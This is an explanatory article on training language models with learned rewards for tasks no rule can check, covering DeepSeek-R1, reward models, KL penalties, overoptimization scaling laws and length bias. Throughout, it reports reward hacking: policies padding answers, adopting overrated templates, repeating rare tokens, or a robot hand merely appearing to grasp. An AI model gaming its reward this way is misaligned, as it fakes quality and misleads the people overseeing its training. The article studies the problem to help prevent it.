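# Training language models on tasks no rule can check: reward hacking, human-labelled data and short reinforcement learning

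## Tasks a rule can check and tasks it cannot

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further to answer requests well. One method for this second phase is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score (the reward), and developers update the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, meaning a source of answers to prompts.

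Reinforcement learning works best where a program can compute the reward, as in much of mathematics and coding. No adequate program exists for writing, advice or role-play, so the reward usually comes from a second neural network that predicts human judgements. Training then reinforces whatever that network scores highly, including answers it overrates. The Chinese company DeepSeek faced this problem when training DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek relied on supervised data that people had checked, and kept the reinforcement learning short.

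### Two prompts

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, printed a few examples from the model's training data. One is a competition problem. For a positive integer $n$, let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2},$$

where the $a_k$ are positive real numbers that add up to 17. Exactly one $n$ makes $S_n$ a whole number, and the task is to find it. The minimum works out as $\sqrt{n^4+289}$, which is whole only for $n=12$, where it equals 145. Another example asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along".

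A program can score responses to the first prompt. It reads the final answer from a fixed place in the response, compares it with 12 and returns 1 or 0. It doesn't check the working, so a lucky guess or two mistakes that cancel earn the same 1 as a sound derivation. But luck seldom produces the right answer over thousands of varied problems, so training on this reward mostly improves the model's mathematics.

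A program can check the poem's closing words and count its lines. The poem in DeepSeek's data, two stanzas about divers who look for treasure and find something else, passes. The sentence "It was tentacles all along" also passes on its own, and so would a shopping list that ended with it. The check covers almost nothing that makes one of these texts better than another.

A score from a fixed check of this sort is a rule-based reward. For R1, DeepSeek compared numbers, expressions and equations with reference answers in mathematics, ran code against test cases, and checked the chosen option in multiple-choice science questions. Reinforcement learning for an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used only such rewards and an equally weighted one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. That run lasted 10,400 training steps, each an update of the policy's parameters. Accuracy on the 2024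 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to score reasoning tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing.

A task is called non-verifiable when no reliable rule-based reward exists for it. Creative writing is the usual example because, as *StoryAlign* (2026) puts it, writing has no standard solutions and its quality is subjective. But tasks with objective answers can be non-verifiable too. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning data because it had no dependable automatic way to check their correctness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading criteria, adds an intermediate case in which a piece of writing may have to meet several requirements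 at once, and a single match against a reference cannot assess them separately. "Non-verifiable" therefore describes the available tools as much as the task, and a better checker can make a task verifiable.

### What each kind of training needs from people

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce chosen example answers. Given a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, SFT adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ (with parameters $\theta$) to increase

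$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the average log-probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning fits the same template with two changes. The answers come from the policy itself, and each one carries a weight that depends on its reward. SFT gives every token of every example a weight of 1. In reinforcement learning the weight can also be negative, which pushes the policy away from an answer.

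To train a model on the tentacle poem with SFT, somebody has to supply a finished poem, or at least check one that a model wrote. With reinforcement learning, people only have to judge the poems that the policy writes, which is usually quicker than writing one. Reinforcement learning saves even more work on the competition problem, because a rule can grade any number of attempts against a single reference number.

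SFT also gives the policy little chance to learn anything its examples lack. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to practise. But SFT gives the policy no score to exploit, which matters a great deal when the available score is unreliable. A bad example still teaches a bad habit, but training does not search for answers that score well despite being worse than anything in the data.

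### Learning a reward from comparisons

People cannot grade every answer during reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training used 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, so even 300 steps would require more than 150,000 judgements. Developers instead collect a limited set of preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. They use these pairs to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people (or a stand-in, such as another language model) prefer. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number.

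The standard method, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred ("chosen") answer $y_c$ the score $r(x,y_c)$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ the score $r(x,y_r)$. The probability that a judge picks the chosen one is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

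Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Each update therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, most strongly where the model had the order wrong.

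This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 3 doesn't show whether a poem is good. The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength for all readers. If 60 readers in 100 prefer the first of two poems, the best-fitting difference is $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41, and the reward model ranks the first poem higher for everyone. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) faults reward models of this type for not explaining why one story beats another.

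### Turning rewards into updates

R1's reinforcement learning used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group. The result, called the advantage, decides how hard the update pushes towards or away from that answer. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

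that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts at the competition problem end in 12, the mean is 0.25, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt teaches nothing. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average for that purpose and saves the memory. Both algorithms also clip the update, so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy too much.

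Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose answers score almost alike, as Lambert points out, and one published variant of GRPO drops the division for this reason. The effect is arguably worse with a learned reward. Sixteen poems whose scores lie within 0.02 of each other yield advantages as large as those of sixteen poems spread over 4 points. If the tiny differences are mostly noise in the reward model, the policy trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality. Likewise, the modest 0.41 gap from the 60–40 split among readers can push the policy towards the majority's favourite as strongly as a large gap would.

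The usual restraint is a penalty on how far the policy moves. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution $P$ differs from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. Here $P$ is the policy's distribution over answers and $Q$ is that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus a multiple $\beta$ of the divergence:

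$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the algorithm samples answers from the policy and compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to them. The penalty is large where the policy assigns high probability to text that is very unlikely under the reference model. Repeated nonsense that gets a high score from a reward model is often text of this kind.

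Because the penalty measures only distance from the reference model, it discourages real improvements as well as exploits when the reference model would rarely have written them. A developer who sets $\beta$ high enough to prevent all exploitation may also prevent most of the learning. In its long runs, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps to leave room for exploration. The penalty then limits how fast the policy drifts, but sets no firm limit on how far it ends up from where it began.

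### Why a reward can be wrong

Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for a quality nobody can compute directly. On non-verifiable tasks, this reward can fail in three ways, which have different remedies.

People may disagree about what is good. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets and the other wrote something looser, and no fact settles which is better. Each person's preferences also shift over time and depend on how the options appear on screen. Collecting more labels measures the disagreement between people more precisely, but the developer still has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

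In other cases people agree but are wrong, because they cannot see the errors. Ten readers without mathematical training who compare two proofs might all choose the one that reads smoothly but has a gap in the fourth line. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which concerns expert writing, makes the general point that preferences from non-expert annotators cannot certify expert quality. This failure is probably the hardest to notice from inside a training project, because high agreement makes the labels look excellent and a reward model can learn them accurately. More labels from the same people would only repeat the mistake, so fixing it requires judges with more expertise or tools that expose the errors.

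Finally, the reward model may predict sound judgements badly. Lambert mentions reward models that cannot fit the preferences and others that overfit their training sample. He also describes policies that raise their scores by repeating rare tokens, which no person ever said they liked, because of an accident in the reward model's training. Better data and retraining do help with these failures, at least until the policy produces a new kind of text that the preference pairs did not cover.

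Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains a high proxy reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but true quality falls. Reward hacking can begin well before overoptimization. For example, a policy might pad its answers because the reward model favours length, but also become more accurate, so that readers are better off overall for a while.

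Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, two problems that are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but poorly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimized policy scores better on both old and new prompts, but the measure itself is flawed. Grading new prompts with the same reward model therefore will not expose the problem. Detecting it requires a different measure, such as human judgements or a test with known answers.

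A small flaw in a reward model does little harm when someone uses the model once to choose between two drafts. But reinforcement learning applies the model to hundreds of new answers at every step and reinforces those that score well. If an answer hits the flaw by chance, similar answers become more common, and the next step reinforces more of them. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. DeepSeek could train R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on answers that a program checked, but it stopped training R1 on learned rewards after a few hundred steps.

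## From 2020: how far a learned reward can be optimized before quality falls

DeepSeek's caution had precedents. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how hard a policy could optimize a reward model before people began to like its answers less. The OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure of quality, scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote. When labellers compared pairs of summaries from the finished models, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

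The team first trained a model with SFT on the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. Paid labellers then compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on their choices with the pairwise loss described above. Finally, the team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train the policy to maximize the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the summaries of an SFT model ten times its size.

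That result doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing careful examples, because the two methods didn't get equal human effort. The comparison labels took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues were unable to spend as many on writing better example summaries for SFT.

To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, the team trained a range of policies on an earlier version of it, each with a different KL penalty. A weaker penalty lets the policy change more to raise its score. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the users' own. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they tended to prefer the summaries that it scored lower.

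One heavily optimized policy settled on a template that the reward model overrated, though each summary still kept the rough gist of its post. A Reddit user had summarized his own post by saying that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and also contained swearing and a closing plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent had the same "stubbornly", misspellings and plea. The policy's KL divergence from the SFT model was about 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the two policies that supplied the main results.

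To address this, the team collected more labels. The final reward model's training data included over 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies that had been optimizing the earlier reward model. The final model could therefore learn to give lower scores to summaries that the earlier one had rewarded but people disliked.

OpenAI then applied the same three stages to general requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the result, InstructGPT, which was built from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT followed by a restrained stage of reinforcement learning became the standard way to train assistants. But developers had no formula for how much restraint a given reward model needed, because measuring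 true quality at many points in many runs would have taken an enormous number of human labels.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. The paper treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth, so the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without human labelling, they could track "true" quality throughout the optimization.

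They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Nobody updates the policy's parameters, but the selection produces a new distribution over answers, and its KL divergence from the original has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence is 1.4 when choosing from 10 answers, 5.9 when choosing from 1,000, and about 10 when choosing from 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, and most of those runs had no KL penalty. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments.

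Under both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a regular curve when plotted against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the initial and the optimized policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling the curve is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

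$R$ is the average gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to the data for a particular reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which is also written $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization raises the gold score, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

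The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment with $n$ up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known defect at the start of training. Its slope at $d=0$ is infinite, which no real run could match, so it probably describes training only after the first small changes to the model.

Larger proxies held up better under optimization. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit all reward model sizes, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as size grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, but repeating the same ones made little difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different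 comparisons gave 0.655.

In a comparison of two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. It had 6 billion parameters and began with better answers than the smaller one, so it gained less from training. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was no wider.

### Where the peak lies

The formula for reinforcement learning gives the best stopping point directly. Written out, it is $R=\alpha d-\beta d\ln d$, and its derivative is

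$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta.$$

Setting this to zero gives $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$, so the peak is at

$$d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

At the peak, $\alpha-\beta\ln d^{*}=\beta$, so the gain is $R(d^{*})=\beta d^{*}$. The gain falls to zero when $\ln d=\alpha/\beta$, which is always at $e$ (about 2.7) times $d^{*}$.

As an illustration, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from any experiment.

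| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 (the peak) | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises the best gain from 3.1 to 5.0. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore justify a much longer run.

The curve is also lopsided. At a distance of $c$ times $d^{*}$, the policy keeps a fraction $c(1-\ln c)$ of the best gain, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. That fraction is 85% halfway to the peak and 61% at twice the peak distance. Gao and colleagues observed that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The same fractions should therefore hold, approximately, for runs of half and twice the ideal length. If the location of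 the peak is unknown, a run that is too short loses less of the gain than one that is too long by the same factor, which is an argument for brief training on preferences, such as R1's 400 steps.

Noise in the proxy does not by itself explain why the curve turns down. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $\hat x$, the average gold score is then

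$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, each point of proxy reward brings half a point of real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to another kind of error, which arises as the policy changes and writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Patterns that were reliable in that data then become unreliable.

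Fresh labels should help with errors of that kind. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k).$$

In the illustrative case, four rounds of 10.3 each would yield a gain of 12.4 instead of 3.1. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over several rounds, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short. Still, the calculation gives a reason for the extra labelling in the summarization project and suggests that a learned reward becomes less reliable the more a model is optimized against it.

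### KL penalties compared with early stopping

A developer can limit $d$ by stopping the run or by penalizing KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two had much the same effect. They trained policies against one reward model with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve without improving the curve itself.

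However, the proxy score at a given KL divergence was higher with a penalty. A penalized run could therefore score better on the proxy it was optimizing without scoring better on the gold standard. According to the paper, this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's clipping also somewhat restrained the runs that had no explicit penalty.

If the finding holds more widely, the choice between the two methods is mostly practical. Early stopping saves computing, while a strong enough penalty lets training continue without much further harm. Either way, somebody has to choose when to stop or how strong to make the penalty. The equivalence assumes a fixed reference model, which DeepSeek's long runs did not have.

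### When the largest errors are not rare enough

A limit on KL divergence protects against a bad reward only if the policy must move far from its starting point to exploit large errors in that reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it must do so depends on the tails of the error distribution, that is, how quickly errors become rarer as they get bigger. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Normally distributed errors have light tails, so very large ones practically never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as personal wealth, extreme values are uncommon but occur often enough to dominate the average.

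For example, suppose the reference model has a tiny probability $q$ of writing an answer that scores at least $t$ points too high. A new policy writes such an answer with probability $p$ and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward rises by at least about $pt$, while its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $p\ln(1/q)$.

Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, with probability $1/t^2$ of exceeding $t$. The probability $q$ of an error of a million points or more is then one in a trillion, and $\ln(1/q)$ is 27.6. A policy that writes such an answer once in a thousand attempts gains 1,000 points on average at a KL divergence below 0.03. If the errors are instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, $\ln(1/q)$ is already 53 for errors of 10 points or more. Writing one of those answers once in a thousand attempts gains about 0.01 points on average at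 a divergence of up to 0.05, which hardly justifies the penalty.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy still gives ordinary answers 999 times in 1,000, so it is no more useful to readers, but its reward is enormous and the change barely counts against a KL limit. Kwa and colleagues proved that under heavy-tailed error, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. If the error is light-tailed, the best policies become increasingly useful as the developer relaxes the penalty. The team also searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found tails consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ because heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

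Present reward models may still be unsafe to optimize without limit. In the 2022 experiments, the gold scores fell even though the proxies were ordinary reward models. A likely reason is that a reward model's errors are systematic rather than random noise around the true quality, so a policy that moves towards higher scores may encounter more of them. A light tail rules out one way for a KL limit to fail, but not this one. Developers can rule out heavy tails by giving the score a fixed maximum, but the policy may still reach that maximum with bad answers.

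### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some methods do without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It uses a mathematical property of the KL-penalized objective from the previous section, where $\beta$ is the multiple of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

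One can turn this around and read an implied reward off any policy. Up to a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt, it is

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

DPO puts this expression into the pairwise loss for reward models, where the constant cancels. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one. The policy writes no new answers during training, so it cannot search for high-scoring ones as it would in reinforcement learning.

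Overoptimization still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to compare the results with the users' own summaries. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Policies with a loose constraint often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse before any pair had been repeated.

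The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the results support the general pattern, that win rates rise and then fall, more than the formula's logarithm. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated at all.

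Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible answers and two contradictory labels. One label ranks the first answer above the second, the other ranks the second above the first, and neither covers the third. The loss is smallest when the policy treats the first two answers alike. A policy that gives each of them a probability of one half therefore minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer. Real preference data cover a minute share of all possible answers, so the loss leaves the policy similarly free to move probability to text that no labeller has seen.

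A pairwise loss can improve while both answers in the pair become less likely. SFT does not allow this, because it raises the probability of the example answers themselves. The difference between supervised data and preference data therefore matters more than the difference between reinforcement learning and its alternatives. A developer who replaces a reward model with DPO removes a network that the policy could exploit, but still has to decide when to stop training.

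The usual training statistics help little with that decision. In the same experiments, among models of the same size, how well a policy wrote was almost unrelated to how accurately its implied reward distinguished chosen from rejected answers. Lambert's rule that detecting overoptimization requires a measure other than the one used in training applies here too.

### How much optimization the data can support

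A reward model that has learned from more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data and saw the expected improvement, but they found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

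$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}.$$

They derived this from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. No method of using the comparisons can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term applies even when the rewards are known exactly. If the policy can move at most a distance $K$ from the reference model, it cannot concentrate enough probability on the best answers to gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

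The second term comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean, so even someone who knew the full ranking of the compared answers could do no better than that. The comparisons carry no information about any other answers. The paper also constructs a set of comparisons and a policy that reach the bound up to a constant factor. The allowance $K$ should therefore grow in line with $\ln(pM)$. A smaller allowance wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

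Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts were real requests to chatbots, about a third of them on coding and roughly 7% on creative writing. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, optimized against each one, and recorded the highest gold score reached. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

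The data thus rule out fast growth but are less decisive about the exact formula. A curve in $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0% in the same setting, and it fit slightly better than the proposed law when the team added noise to the labels for the smallest proxy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies, at least with noise-free labels.

With either curve, buying more comparisons of the same kind soon becomes an expensive way to improve a policy. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the data five-hundredfold but raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

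In 2022, Gao and colleagues traced how quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimized against a given reward model. The 2026 law from Aouad and colleagues describes how the peak of that curve moves as the data grow. Their formula levels off once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$ and has no downturn, because it covers only the best result a developer could achieve, not the decline that follows further optimization.

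Their tests also did not include reinforcement learning. They used best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 answers, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, and a method that reweights a fixed pool of answers to imitate the ideal result of KL-penalized training. The 2022 experiments showed that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the numerical value of the recommended allowance does not carry over to it. The theory also assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. It therefore doesn't cover projects that collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, which was the remedy Stiennon and colleagues found.

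### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

Both sets of experiments used a neural network's output as "true quality". This made the measurements affordable but removed most of the difficulties of human judgement.

People often disagree about which answer is better. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A gold model gives each answer a single score, and in the 2022 experiments its labels never conflicted. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, the gains still followed roughly the same curve. But lasting differences in taste, unlike random noise, don't average out as comparisons accumulate, and no experiment with one gold score can show how a policy behaves under them.

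Gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes. When a policy finds an error that they share, both scores go up and the result looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues, whose reward models all had the GPT-3 design, give this kind of correlation as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. In the 2026 experiments, the gold model and the proxies came from different model families, which probably reduces the overlap but can't remove it, since both are language models trained on large amounts of human text.

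One prompt in the 2022 experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy ranked a sponge highest, and the gold model scored that answer 0.48. From 30,000 answers, the proxy ranked highest a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles, which the gold model scored 0.55. The experiment therefore counted the extra optimization as an improvement, even though the sponge was the correct answer. One riddle is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the gold score can rise when most readers would think the answer had become worse.

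There is much less evidence from people. Stiennon and colleagues' sweep confirms the rise and fall with human labellers, but only for one task and one reward model of 1.3 billion parameters. Even human labels can miss the problem. Gao and colleagues think the main thing their set-up does not capture is the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. They mention an earlier project in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging its attempts, and the hand learned only to look as if it were grasping the ball. A gold model trained on those judgements would have scored the trick as a success, so the curve would have shown no decline.

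## 2022–2025: which errors in learned rewards get exploited

The overoptimization curve shows that quality falls, but not how the policy's answers change. Many documented exploits begin with a feature that accompanies quality in the preference data. Suppose people compare answers to medical questions, and the more thorough answer in each pair tends to be both better and longer. A reward model that scores answers partly by length will then predict many of their choices correctly. The policy can raise its score by adding useful detail or by padding, and padding is easier. Its new answers may therefore be longer without being more thorough, but the reward model, trained on the old answers, still gives them high scores.

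### Length and formatting

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write both better and worse replies. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

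The team then sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If a policy had learned something besides length, its answers should outscore the SFT model's answers of the same length. On WebGPT, these within-band gains made up only 2% of the total reward gain, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers closer to their original length, gave 15%.

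Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\operatorname{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ is between 120 and 250 depending on the dataset. Language models prompted to imitate human annotators then compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's answers.

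| Win rate against the SFT model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure the learned rewards contributed almost nothing beyond length. The imitation annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the length-only policy wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and still won more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged meaningless padding, so the policy became more descriptive as its answers grew longer. Without the penalty, its win rates on those datasets dropped to 53% and 51%. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful to readers.

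The preference data favoured long answers only slightly. The longer answer won 56% of the WebGPT comparisons, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Reward models seem to have learned this preference from a small set of easy examples and then applied it everywhere. Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' confidence in each training pair, which stayed close to zero for most pairs. The pairs on which a model became confident were largely those where the longer answer had won, and when a model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer.

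One remedy for length bias is to discard preference pairs until long and short answers win equally often. DeepSeek later matched the lengths of the answers in R1's preference pairs. In the 2023 experiments, balancing worked on one of three datasets. On Stack, it produced a policy whose answers were shorter than the SFT model's and beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Measures applied during reinforcement learning, such as penalizing length or leaving out long answers, slowed the growth in length without stopping it, and they often prevented the policy from learning at all.

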